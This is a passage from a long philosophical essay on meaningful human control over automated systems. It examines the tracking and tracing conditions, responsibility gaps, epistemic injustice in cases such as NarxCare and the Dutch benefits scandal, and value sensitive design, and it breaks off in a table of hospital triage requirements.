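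Even the repaired rule ranks reasons only by distance, not by importance. Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver can avoid her only by crossing a solid white line. The law against crossing it is more distal than the intention to swerve, so the rule puts the law first unless someone has also given the car an even more distal reason to protect life. The outcome therefore depends on who chose the car's reasons and which ones they included.

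### Good reasons and the reasons people act on

Lucy intended to keep going straight because she believed the road was clear, but the wreck was a reason to swerve whether or not she knew about it. Veluwenkamp argues that writers on meaningful human control have blurred this distinction between motivating and normative reasons. A *motivating reason* is the reason for which someone acts, which on an influential view consists of a belief and a desire. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an action.

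People can be mistaken about their normative reasons in two ways. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. She may be wrong about the weather. Someone else might be right about the weather but fail to see that rain is a reason to take an umbrella.

This distinction doesn't correspond to the one between proximal and distal reasons. A driver can be wrong about whether to steer to the right and about whether her career plan is a good one. Veluwenkamp considers the proximity scale useful, but objects that the intentions, plans and values on it aren't strictly reasons. He thinks the scale should order normative reasons, both proximal and distal.

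His argument relies on the theory of responsibility from which the tracking condition comes. If responsiveness to motivating reasons were enough, that theory would imply that the drug addict is in control. If the tracking condition is plausible because of this theory, it must use the word "reason" in the same sense as the theory does.

Reason internalists hold that normative reasons always depend on a person's motivations. Veluwenkamp replies that many of them mean the motivations people would have in some idealised condition, so it would still be a mistake for a system to track what people actually want. Other internalists accept that a thoroughly bad person may have no reason to be moral, which would leave the tracking condition with much less moral content.

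The normative reading is the better interpretation, but it's harder to design for. Designers can ask people what they intend or observe what they do, but they have no comparable way to measure what people have good reason to do. In practice, a system designed to track normative reasons tracks somebody's beliefs about them. A heating system that overrides an elderly man who turns the temperature down might protect him from the cold, or it might impose the manufacturer's idea of comfort on someone who can't afford the bill.

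The two readings also seem to lead to different verdicts on the commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judge that she is in control and culpable, which fits the motivating reading. But the normative reasons include the lives of the people the law protects, and the weapon doesn't respond to those. If that means she lacks meaningful control, she seems to have an excuse, which is absurd.

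One way to avoid this result is to remember that the commander is part of the socio-technical system. She recognised the reasons against the attack and could have acted on them by keeping the weapon switched off. People remain responsible when they could have responded to good reasons and chose not to. On this view, the whole system could respond to normative reasons through her, and she is culpable because she ignored them. The weapon is still defective, and a commander who didn't know about the defect might have an excuse.

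### Whose control is it?

Veluwenkamp's second argument concerns the claim that tracking helps identify who is responsible. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio hold that identifying whose reasons a system tracks helps determine who controls it. Veluwenkamp also quotes Calvert and colleagues, who wrote that drivers are fully responsible for what a vehicle does to the extent that it fully responds to their intentions.

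Some reasons apply only to particular people. If I should visit a woman in hospital because she is *my* mother, the reason is *agent-relative*, and a stranger doesn't share it. If I should visit her because the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, the reason is *agent-neutral*, because anyone who could produce as much happiness by visiting her would have the same reason. Classical utilitarianism, which holds that people should do whatever produces the most happiness, implies that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

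Suppose a car responds to the fact that braking would save a pedestrian's life. If this reason is agent-neutral, it's a reason for the driver, the designer and the regulator alike. The car then tracks the reasons of all three, so tracking can't establish which of them is in control. Veluwenkamp concludes that tracking can't identify the responsible person if all reasons are agent-neutral. Motivating reasons would avoid this problem because each person has her own beliefs and desires, but he has already argued that motivating reasons are the wrong kind.

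He considers three responses. Defenders of tracking could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this would commit them to rejecting many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, but would then need a new argument for why tracking matters. He prefers the third response, which is to give up the idea that tracking assigns responsibility. Tracking would require the system to respond to the right reasons and facts, and only the tracing condition would identify who is responsible.

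Baum and colleagues defend a role for tracking. They consider a research-group leader whose AI agent handles her email. As a member of her institution, she has a reason to keep unpublished work confidential, and as a supervisor, she has a reason to make time for her students. Even if these duties ultimately rest on reasons that everyone shares, they apply to her through her roles, so an agent that responds to them is responding to *her* reasons. Baum and colleagues accept that this restricts the account to cases where someone has such a role.

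This works well for one person with one assistant, but less well for the car. A driver, a designer and a regulator must all protect pedestrians, but their roles give them different duties. The driver should watch the road, for example, while the designer should fit sensors that work in the dark. When the car fails to brake, we have to find out who neglected their duty and whether they could have done better. Knowing that the car failed to track the pedestrian doesn't settle either question, so Veluwenkamp's division of labour seems right for systems that many people shape.

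### Reasons that never reach the system

A rule for ranking reasons applies only to reasons that somebody has taken into account. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) point out that a system can track relevant reasons only if they are available to it, and argue that people with little power often can't make their reasons available.

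The paper's main example is NarxCare, a system used in the United States to help doctors decide whether to prescribe opioids. It scores each patient's risk of addiction or drug misuse. The developers haven't fully disclosed how it works, but the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva has described factors such as a criminal record, a history of sexual assault and the distance a patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy. A long journey might mean that someone is shopping around for drugs, or just that they live in the countryside. In one study, 20% of the patients flagged for apparent doctor and pharmacy shopping had cancer.

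Better data might correct some of these errors, but Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that only the patient can provide some relevant information, such as how the pain affects her and why she made the journey. They describe a woman with endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. A hospital discharged her because of a high score without giving her a chance to explain, and it later turned out that her record included medication for her pet.

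Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe this as *epistemic injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wrongs done to people in their capacity as knowers. It includes giving someone's word less credibility than it deserves because of prejudice. They warn that when patients are treated only as sources of data, the "relevant" reasons can end up being those of whoever has the most power. Doctors can be affected too. A doctor who prescribes opioids despite a high score risks legal liability and even losing her licence, so she may follow the score when her own judgement and the patient's account both contradict it.

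*What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) summarises the argument as an objection to systems that admit only "model-recognisable preferences". This captures part of it, but in the NarxCare case the doctor can hear the patient. The problem is that the score and the legal pressure give the doctor reasons to disregard what the patient says. A text box for patients' comments would achieve little if nobody were free to act on them.

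Cao adds that people may form their reasons only while using a system. An image generator can learn that an artist used to like blue, but this doesn't show whether she has a reason to use it in her present picture. She may find out only by seeing and rejecting several versions. If the generator keeps offering what she liked before, and she keeps accepting it, her past choices gradually replace her present judgement. Cao therefore wants tracking to include people's ability to form new reasons during the work and to change its direction. The proposal is conceptual, and Cao acknowledges that it isn't an empirically validated measure.

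*Privilege Under Review* (2026) challenges claims of epistemic injustice in health AI more generally. It argues that these claims depend on assumptions that need demonstrable support, and that without it there is reason to think no injustice has occurred. It also disputes that epistemic injustice is always in tension with meaningful human control.

The demand for evidence is fair. The cancer figure suggests that the flags are often misleading, but not that doctors disbelieved those patients. In another study, clinicians reported declining to prescribe to new patients with worrying drug-monitoring profiles, except for acute conditions they could verify. This shows that the profiles affect treatment, but not how often a patient's explanation would have justified a different decision. However, tracking can fail without prejudice. If the woman with endometriosis had a good reason for treatment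 and nothing she said could affect the decision, the system failed to respond to a relevant reason, whether or not anyone doubted her honesty.

### Who may settle a conflict?

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio leave the choice of reasons to normative debate, in which they expect reasonable people and policy-makers to disagree. Baum and colleagues similarly argue that two careful people in the same position could give an AI agent different priorities without either being unreasonable. They conclude that the person who sets the priorities should revise them as new cases arise, and that others should be able to challenge them. But allowing people to challenge the priorities doesn't settle who decides if the disagreement persists.

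Nobody has an equally good claim to settle every conflict. Lucy has a strong claim to decide between her own comfort and her own safety, but a weak one to decide how much danger other road users should accept. A manufacturer knows what its car can do, but it also wants to sell cars, and the public hasn't authorised it to rank people's interests. Designers can use systematic methods to find out what matters to the people a system affects, but those people may still disagree.

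A legislature has a better claim to settle conflicts between strangers, because it answers to the public and its rules apply to everyone. This is a reason to give laws priority over a driver's wishes, as the two rules do, but a limited one. Legislatures also pass unjust laws, and a car that always put the law first would obey a law requiring it to take dissidents to the police. The people whom a system disadvantages may also have had little influence on its rules.

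Even a just law doesn't settle how a machine should enforce it. If John had driven away in an ordinary car, a court might have punished him later, but he could first have explained, for example, that he was rushing a badly injured passenger to hospital. His automated car enforces the duty before anyone can hear his explanation. A legislature that wanted cars to behave like this would have to decide separately which exceptions the car should recognise and whether the driver could override it when it missed one.

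## What must people understand to be responsible for a system?

Even if a legislature has decided which reasons an automated car should respond to and when it may overrule its driver, somebody still has to know whether the car behaves that way and see it as their job to act if it doesn't. The tracing condition is about this person. It comes from the second half of guidance control, Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process leading to an action be the agent's own.

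A person's way of making decisions can respond to reasons without being her own. A brainwashed man may plan carefully and adapt to circumstances, but he does so for reasons that someone else planted in him. Fischer and Ravizza therefore hold that people are responsible only if they have "taken responsibility" for the way they make decisions. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's summary of this *ownership condition*, the person must see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may blame her, or have other moral reactions to her, because of those effects. She must also base both beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way.

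A person can take responsibility for an outcome without controlling every step that leads to it. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter can't influence how it lands, but she is responsible for the result because she chose the method knowing that it was random. The user of an automated system is in a similar position if she knows what she is relying on, but often she doesn't.

### From the drunk driver to the pilot

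A driver may be so drunk when he crashes that he can no longer make responsible decisions. People still blame him, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive and that this could cause a serious accident. Philosophers say that his responsibility *traces* back to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea instead, he would have made no such choice, and the responsibility would trace back to whoever drugged him.

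The drunk driver made both the earlier choice and the later mistake, but with an automated system, several people may have made the earlier choices and a machine may carry out the final action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend tracing to these cases with the example of a collision avoidance system, which makes an aircraft swerve when another comes dangerously close. Pilots defer to it by default in a split-second emergency, but they can override it and sometimes should, such as when the other pilot is obviously overriding his own system.

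Suppose a pilot ought to override the system to avoid a collision but finds that the cockpit prevents him from doing so. Van den Hoven holds that the pilot should have checked beforehand whether his working environment would allow him to do what he ought to do, or had someone else inspect it. If he could have checked and didn't, he is responsible for the collision because of that omission.

No pilot can inspect a whole aircraft, so he relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of them did their job badly and the pilot had no way of knowing, the responsibility may trace back to that person. Their duties include making sure the pilot can fulfill his own.

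Van den Hoven uses the term *meta-task responsibility* for a duty to see to it that conditions allow someone to carry out a task, and to do so without causing harm. *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, van den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) gives the example of someone who has to make the correct payments on Friday. Before Friday, she has a duty to ensure, as far as possible, that she will be able to make them. Other relevant people share this duty, and they must not do things that would prevent her from paying. For designers, meta-task responsibility includes a duty not to make it impossible or unduly difficult for users to find out whether a system will let them do their job.

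This could lead to an endless series of checks, since the inspector also relies on instruments that someone else made. To limit the checks, Van den Hoven says that before users act on the output of a system they can't check while they work, they should look into whether it is acceptable. The effort should be proportional to the harm they could reasonably expect if the output were wrong. A clerk should therefore examine software used to accuse families of fraud much more carefully than software used to order stationery, which they can more or less trust.

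Sattlegger and colleagues apply the idea to fraud detection. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for risk of fraud. Officials then examined the high-scoring applications by hand. The authority forced families to repay tens of thousands of euros over errors as small as a missing signature.

The officials saw the score but not what had produced it. For most of this period, not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, so an official couldn't tell whether a high score reflected something suspicious in the claim or partly the applicant's nationality. Sattlegger and colleagues conclude that the developers and senior managers had a meta-task responsibility towards the officials and failed to meet it. They also think the officials had a duty to raise concerns about the model.

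Their evidence comes from government reports and independent inquiries. It is good evidence that officials lacked the information they needed, but it doesn't establish what they would have done with that information. Sattlegger and colleagues note that nobody knows how much freedom officials had to depart from a score, or what would have happened to them if they had done so. Ministers wanted the benefits office to run like a machine, without exceptions, so a better screen might not have been enough.

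### What counts as understanding?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn tracing into a condition with two clauses. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must meet both:

- (a) They understand, or are in a position to understand, the capabilities of the system and the possible effects of its use.
- (b) They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to them because of how the system affects the world and the role they occupy.

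A system that fails this condition might still respond very well to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare it to a brainwashed man, whose behaviour responds to someone else's reasons rather than his own.

Clause (a) can be very demanding. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The general needs to know its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that people operate, and whether civilians may be in the area. She has to judge whether it can comply with the laws of war in that place, whether the mission calls for closer supervision, and whether her staff could switch it off immediately. She also has to consider whether the enemy could tamper with its software and how much training its operators have had. Because the task is so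 hard, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't think official procedures alone keep commanders in control.

Kozlovski points out that "understand" could mean knowing how a system typically behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic. The framework is deliberately open on this point so that it can apply to different kinds of systems. For many purposes it seems enough to know how the system behaves, as long as this includes how it behaves when things go wrong. Drivers need to know that a car takes longer to stop on ice, but not the physics of friction. Almost everything on Saxon's list is also about what the weapon would do under particular conditions.

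Knowing how a system usually behaves isn't always enough, though. Kozlovski discusses a scenario from a 2022 paper by Baum and colleagues, in which Herbert, a personnel manager, uses software that recommends whom to hire. It advises him to reject an applicant, April, and he does. The software is biased against Black women, but it is accredited, and Herbert justifiably believes it is unbiased. He knows he is rejecting April but doesn't know he is discriminating against her. Kozlovski agrees with Baum and colleagues that Herbert isn't to blame. He adds that Herbert can't explain why the software produced this result, and that the decision doesn't reveal anything about Herbert's values.

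Kozlovski argues that it is far from sufficient for the software to give its reasons. If the software combines thousands of variables that each contribute a little, a short list of "main reasons" may mislead Herbert. Good reasons also often support more than one candidate. Suppose the software reports that it ranked another applicant, Abigail, higher because of her experience. April may have had better qualifications, and the report doesn't explain why experience mattered more. To defend the decision as his own, Herbert would need to know and agree with the trade-offs the designers had built in.

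Kozlovski accepts that a list of reasons may be enough to check that a decision didn't rest on clearly bad ones. Even this check can be difficult, because a self-learning model with no data on applicants' ethnicity can use something correlated with it, such as their postcode. Herbert would see "postcode" on the list and might think it was about commuting.

### The right knowledge in the wrong person

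Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which a weapon is outside meaningful human control even though its programmers know its limits well and nobody intends to misuse it. The programmers don't feel responsible for its use because they assume that commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training or experience with it.

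| | Understands the weapon's limits | Accepts responsibility for its use |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Yes | No |
| Commanders | No | Yes |

Each column contains a "yes", but neither row has two "yes" entries. Let U(x) mean that person x understands the system and R(x) mean that x accepts responsibility for it. The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one", and ∧ means "and".

- The split case: ∃x U(x) ∧ ∃y R(y)
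- What tracing requires: ∃x (U(x) ∧ R(x))

The second statement implies the first, but not vice versa. An organisation could therefore employ excellent engineers and conscientious commanders and still fail the condition. An auditor who checked only the engineers' knowledge and the commanders' sense of duty would miss the failure.

It's less clear that the case fails the condition as worded, because a person can meet both clauses just by being "in a position to understand". The programmers could perhaps have worked out that people would blame them for saying nothing about the weapon's limits. If so, they meet clause (b) as well as clause (a), and there is no gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's verdict seems right only if the programmers had good reason to think the commanders were ready for the job, and the commanders had no good opportunity to learn otherwise.

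Without the words "in a position to", a general could escape blame by refusing to read the manual. But they make the condition weaker as a way to prevent harm, because a general who could have read the manual and didn't will still use the weapon badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing is more than a way to find someone to blame afterwards, and that it requires people who are "capable and motivated" to prevent bad outcomes. To prevent those outcomes, someone has to actually understand the system.

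The two clauses also leave out the power to act. Suppose a safety engineer discovers that an automated car can't detect cyclists at dusk. She understands the danger and knows that people may rightly hold her to account for what she does about it. She warns her managers, but they release the car anyway. She seems to meet both clauses, although she couldn't stop the release.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci deal with this in a later version of the condition. For each relevant action of the system, at least one identifiable person must have sufficient knowledge of the system's capabilities and limitations, sufficient moral awareness of her role, and the capacity to comply with that role. They describe tracing as a fit between the system and people's technical, motivational and moral capacities. The safety engineer lacks the capacity to comply, so her knowledge is no longer enough to satisfy the condition.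 Someone who knows her duty and could carry it out is not enough either if she has no motivation to do so, for instance because her superiors reward her only for speed.

### One person or many?

Requiring only one such person may seem odd when hundreds of people build and run a system. If each of them contributes a little to a harm, why should one person's understanding matter?

Tracing sets a minimum, so the person who meets it isn't necessarily the only one responsible, or even the one most to blame. It also matters who the person is. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention pollution, to which individuals each contribute so little that it probably wouldn't make sense to hold them legally liable for their share. One driver who understands smog perfectly can't prevent it, but a regulator might. Preventing harms like this takes more than a well-informed person somewhere in the chain, because somebody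 also needs power over what many people do.

The later version requires a person *for each* relevant action, and these can be different people. One engineer may understand the brakes and another the sensors. This answers the opposite worry, that requiring even one person is too demanding because nobody can understand the whole of a large system. That would be a serious objection if the same person had to understand everything.

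People can each understand their own part of a system and still miss a harm that comes from the way the parts interact. Suppose a hospital's heart monitor waits 15 seconds before raising an alarm, because patients often disturb the sensors by moving. The paging software, from another company, holds messages for up to 30 seconds so nurses receive them in groups. Each team understands its own delay and has a good reason for it, but nobody knows about the combined delay. When a patient's heart stops, the nurse may not hear about it for 45 seconds.

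For tracing to hold here, the hospital would have to make somebody responsible for how the two products work together, and both companies would have to tell that person about the delays. This is feasible with two products, but fifty products form 1,225 pairs, and some harms involve three or more products at once. At some point, the only way to satisfy the condition may be to build a simpler system, or to use the complicated one only where its failures do little damage.

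### The person who takes the blame

If an organisation has to identify a responsible person, it may just pick one. That person may be a human operator who had little control over an automated system but is blamed when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

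According to Kozlovski, nobody could satisfy the tracing condition by arbitrarily declaring that the safety driver, or a software engineer, was responsible for what Uber's test car did in Tempe. The responsible person must have the relevant physical and mental training, and the system must make it technically possible for them to act on their responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci likewise think tracing makes blame fairer, because it guards against both scapegoating the driver and holding nobody responsible.

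In a well-known philosophical example, a captain is about to have a group of prisoners shot. He tells a man called Jim that if Jim selects one prisoner to die, the rest can live. If Jim refuses, all of them will die. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that responsibility lies with the captain, who created the choice, and not with Jim. A company that has a supervisor oversee a machine she can't realistically correct isn't threatening anyone, but it has also created a situation in which someone else seems to make the fatal choice.

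A company could still misuse the condition. It could send the supervisor on a course, have her sign a form accepting responsibility, and present both in court as evidence that she understood. The training would make her easier to blame without making her better able to prevent an accident. One safeguard is to test, before anyone signs the form, whether ordinary people with that training can do the job in the time available. If they can't, a signature would show only that she agreed to something impossible, and the responsibility should trace back to whoever designed the job.

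### Failures for which nobody is to blame

Some philosophers think it's sometimes acceptable for a system to cause harm without anyone being to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a careful version of this view by Simpson and Müller (2016). Bridges and buildings occasionally collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions. Society accepts that nobody is to blame for these accidents, and Simpson and Müller think society can treat AI the same way.

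Simpson and Müller argue that society must reduce the total risk from technology and also minimise the risk to each person involved, so saving lives overall isn't enough to make a technology acceptable. Engineers should then build systems to a *tolerance level* for failure that is as low as technologically feasible. If a technology meets these demands and an accident still happens, there may be nobody to blame, but Simpson and Müller don't consider this a moral problem.

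Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some of these gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable, but they disagree with Simpson and Müller about how to tell which ones. They object first that Simpson and Müller come close to assuming what they need to prove. People know what reasonable care involves with bridges, but whether anyone can set such a standard for AI is the very point in dispute, because the behaviour of some systems is hard to foresee and many different people influence it. Designers may not even be able to know that a system treats some people unfairly.

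This objection works better against some systems than others. If a program stays the same and people use it in familiar conditions, engineers can measure how often it fails and compare the result with a standard, much as they do with bridges. If it keeps learning, or people keep finding new uses for it, its past failure rate may be of little use for predicting how often it will fail in the future.

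Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also object that "as low as technologically feasible" makes the tolerance level look like a technical question for experts. Engineers may honestly believe they did all anyone could expect, while the public reasonably disagrees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note a trend away from courts relying exclusively on expert professional opinion to decide whether doctors were negligent, because such opinion can be biased or reflect the interests of the profession.

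Simpson and Müller could reply that a legislature might set the level instead, but it would need more guidance than "as low as feasible". A self-driving car that never exceeds 10 km/h is technologically feasible and would kill very few people, but hardly anyone would want one. The level therefore has to depend on how much safety people are willing to give up for speed, which isn't a technical question. There can still be a tolerance level, but feasibility can't determine what it should be.

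A tolerance level also applies to a rate of failure, not to single accidents. If regulators allow a surgical robot to fail once in 100,000 operations and surgeons use it a million times, ten failures would be within the standard. Nine might have been unavoidable, while the tenth happened because a technician skipped a check. Somebody has to investigate each failure to find this out, and all ten patients are still owed an explanation.

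### Do responsibility gaps exist?

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are any responsibility gaps, meaning cases where blame is appropriate but there is nobody to receive it. They argue that when an autonomous machine harms someone, either the harm is blameless or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame.

*Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (Khomkhunsorn, 2025) uses a similar argument to deny that there is a gap in culpability. It counts a harm as blameless if the person involved didn't intend it, wasn't negligent or reckless, and couldn't control the accident. For example, an attentive driver within the speed limit may kill a pedestrian who suddenly runs into the road. The driver will probably feel terrible, but it would be unfair to blame him.

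For harms that do call for blame, Khomkhunsorn argues that partial or indirect control over what a machine does is enough for responsibility, whereas Matthias and others assume that control must be full and direct. People who start a system, supervise it and can stop it have this weaker control, as do those who design it to respond to human reasons. Khomkhunsorn concludes that if an AI system causes morally unacceptable harm, some human being has failed.

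This argument is weakest on what people must know to be responsible. Khomkhunsorn sets that question aside on the grounds that people who use AI where lives are at risk can in principle foresee the danger. But someone can foresee that a car may hit somebody without foreseeing the particular failure that makes it do so. The attentive driver in his example also knew that pedestrians sometimes run into the road. If such general knowledge doesn't make the driver culpable, it can't by itself make a designer culpable.

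*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) uses a different definition, which makes it easier to argue that gaps exist. It describes a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility anyone can bear according to leading theories and how much someone should bear according to robust intuitions. Suppose 20 people each make a small mistake in building a medical device, and together these mistakes kill a patient. Each person deserves mild criticism, but many people would feel that 20 mild criticisms aren't enough for a death.

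Someone who denies that responsibility gaps exist can answer that the feeling is wrong, because a worse outcome doesn't make anyone's mistake worse. But people tend to blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who gets home safely, even if both made the same choice. Philosophers have long argued, without reference to AI, about whether this makes sense. Oimann and Tollon (2025) similarly conclude in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility, not in advanced technology.

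Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real problem is a *control gap*: some autonomous machines pose more than a morally acceptable level of risk. Engineers can work on this gap without first settling who deserves blame. Meaningful human control is only one of the four ways to close control gaps that Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) suggest in *Artificial agents*. The others are safety engineering, social control, and artificial agents that attain moral agency.

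*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a *control misalignment* is a wrong distribution of control. The distinction is useful because they need different remedies. In the Dutch benefits case, better records might help investigators find out who added nationality to the model, but they wouldn't have given the officials any more control over its use. In the split case, even if investigators had perfect records of what the programmers and commanders knew, people who overrated the weapon would still have control.

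These proposals leave most of the tracing condition intact, since somebody has to understand a machine to judge whether its risk is acceptable. If only the level of risk counts, there may be nothing wrong with a machine that has a very good safety record but that nobody really understands, whereas on the Delft account that machine isn't under meaningful human control. The Delft account seems too strict for a simple pump that has worked for decades in the same conditions. It is more convincing when conditions change, because the safety record then becomes less reliable and someone has to notice that.

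Khomkhunsorn doesn't think that denying the gap in culpability solves the wider problem either. He is more worried that people who work with AI stop seeing its actions as their own. He cites Mary Cummings, who studies how people work with automation and has argued that it can create a "moral buffer" between people and their actions. Operators may give up their sense of responsibility because they think the machine is in charge. Khomkhunsorn adds that a system may be most dangerous when it works well most of the time, because people then stop questioning it.

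This would undermine clause (b), and an instruction to feel responsible may not fix it. Khomkhunsorn borrows the philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea that moral skills need repeated practice, and suggests that taking responsibility is one of these skills. The suggestion that people gradually lose this skill through long use of AI is more speculative than the finding that they rely on automation too much. But if it's correct, someone who approves a thousand correct recommendations in a row gets very little practice, and designers would have a reason to leave people some real decisions, including some that the machine could make just as well.

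## How does value sensitive design turn control into requirements?

A designer who wants to leave people some real decisions has to work out which ones, how much time people get for each, and what they need to know. The tracking and tracing conditions don't specify these details, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked to *value sensitive design*, in which designers consider human values from the start of a project.

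Suppose a hospital wants software that ranks the patients in its emergency department by urgency. A nurse at the front desk enters each patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure. The software flags patients who seem to need immediate treatment and ranks the others. Doctors follow the list unless a nurse changes it. In this invented example, about 200 patients arrive each day, and four of them actually need immediate treatment.

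### Whom does the system affect?

Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed value sensitive design in the field of human-computer interaction. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) dates the approach's beginnings to the 1980s, while *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) dates them to the mid-1990s. Friedman and her colleagues use "value" to mean whatever is important to people in their lives, with an emphasis on ethics.

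The method combines three kinds of investigation. *Conceptual* investigations clarify whom a technology affects and what the relevant values mean. In the hospital, someone has to decide whether "urgent" means in danger or also in severe pain. *Empirical* investigations examine people and their surroundings through interviews, observation or experiments. A researcher might spend several nights at the front desk and notice that nurses learn a lot from how patients walk in, information the software doesn't receive. *Technical* investigations examine what the technology does or could do. Engineers might discover that the software was trained on old waiting lists and reproduces their mistakes. The investigations have no fixed order, because a result in one often sends designers back to another.

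Friedman and her colleagues distinguish *direct* stakeholders, who interact with a technology, from *indirect* stakeholders, who don't use it but feel its effects. In one project they describe, researchers studying a phone app for bus passengers found that the drivers were important indirect stakeholders. In the hospital, the nurses and doctors are direct stakeholders, while the patients are indirect stakeholders because they never touch the software. A designer who consulted only users would therefore leave out the patients, even though a wrong ranking could kill them.

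Friedman and colleagues describe 14 methods, several of which help designers find out what matters to stakeholders. One is the *value scenario*, a story about a technology in use that draws attention to indirect stakeholders and to the effects of widespread, long-term use. Designers can write these stories themselves or ask stakeholders to. In one project, homeless young people wrote scenarios about mobile phones and safety.

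A scenario for the hospital might take place on a winter night two years after the software arrived. Fifty people are waiting. A man who speaks little of the local language points to his stomach, the nurse enters "abdominal pain", and the software puts him 31st. He is bleeding internally. The nurse has seen the list turn out right hundreds of times, so she doesn't look up when he turns pale. Ambulance crews have also noticed that the word "chest" moves patients up the list and have started using it freely. Testing the software on old records would reveal none of these problems, but designers could do something about all of them.

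Another method, *value dams and flows*, helps designers choose between options. They first remove the dams, which are options that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly oppose. From the rest, they favour the flows, which are options that many stakeholders like. Suppose 3 of the 60 people whom the hospital consults strongly object to a public screen showing each patient's name and place in the queue, including a woman who is hiding from a violent husband. The method rightly protects her by ruling out the screen, whereas a majority vote might allow it.

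But a log of who changed the list and when would also be a dam if three managers strongly objected to it because it might reveal that the department is short of staff. In *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, a short workshop paper from June 2026, Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues criticize the method for adding up people's responses without taking account of differences in power or other ethically relevant differences between groups. The hospital could reduce this problem by asking for the reasons behind each objection, but somebody would then have to judge those reasons, not just count the objections.

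### From a value to a requirement

Even if everyone in the hospital agreed that safety and human control mattered, an engineer would still need specific requirements to build a system. Van de Poel derives requirements from values in two steps. The first is to *conceptualise* a value by clarifying what it means in general. The second is to *specify* it by translating it into norms and requirements for a particular context.

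The first step can change the whole design. In Van de Poel's example of a health app, if privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control over one's information, the app needs an interface where users choose who sees what and can change their minds. If it means that information should flow only where people would find it appropriate, such as to a doctor but not an employer, the designers have to establish those norms beforehand and build them in. "Urgency" can also mean different things. A man with a kidney stone may be in agony but in little danger, while a woman with mild tightness in her chest may be having a heart attack. Accuracy tests can't show who should come first until the hospital has decided what the ranking is for.

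For the second step, van de Poel proposed the *values hierarchy*, which has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm describes what it takes to respect or promote the value in a given context. A design requirement is specific enough to build to and to check. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) summarises a general lecture on design for values in which van de Poel used housing for hens as an example. The value was animal welfare, and one norm was that a hen should have enough living space. This led to requirements for at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area.

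Designers make a value more specific as they move down the hierarchy. The steps aren't logical deductions, since the concept of welfare alone doesn't imply a floor area of 450 cm². Someone might accept the value and reject the number, or accept the number and point out that hens also need a nest. Each element is *for the sake of* the one above it, so the floor area is for the sake of living space, which is for the sake of welfare. Tracing these links helps people locate a disagreement. A farmer and a vet may find that they agree about welfare and living space, and differ only on how much space is enough.

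For Van de Poel, a norm must be an appropriate and sufficient response to the value. A requirement must be more specific than the norm about where it applies, what it aims at and which actions achieve that aim. For example, the norm "Nurses can correct the list" becomes a requirement once it covers every waiting patient at any hour, aims at a change that lasts until a person reverses it, and allows a nurse to make the change within ten seconds.

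### Requirements for the hospital

Two norms follow from tracking, which requires the whole system to respond to the relevant human reasons:

- **A.** The ranking changes with facts that bear on a patient's urgency, and with nothing else.
- **B.** Staff and patients can bring in reasons that the software lacks.

Two more follow from tracing, which requires somebody to understand the system and their own responsibility for it:

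- **C.** The people who use the list know when it is likely to be wrong.
- **D.** At any moment, an identifiable person knows that the list is her responsibility and is able to change it.

In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven distinguished three levels at which people can design for these conditions: the device, its environment, and social and institutional practices, including training. An engineer who considered just the device would probably write only the first three requirements in this table.

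| Level | Requirement (illustrative numbers) | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Device | 1. The software flags at least 98% of patients who need immediate treatment. It reaches this figure separately for children, people over 75 and people who need an interpreter. | A |
| Device | 2. In 1,000 pairs of test records that differ only in home address, both records always get the same rank. | A |
| Device | 3. A nurse can move any patient up within 10 seconds, and the software doesn't move the patient back down. | B, D |
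| Environment | 4. A nurse at the front desk can see at least 95% of the seats in the waiting room. | B |
| Environment | 5. The front desk has a video link to interpreters, who answer within 3 minutes in 9 out of 10 calls. | B |
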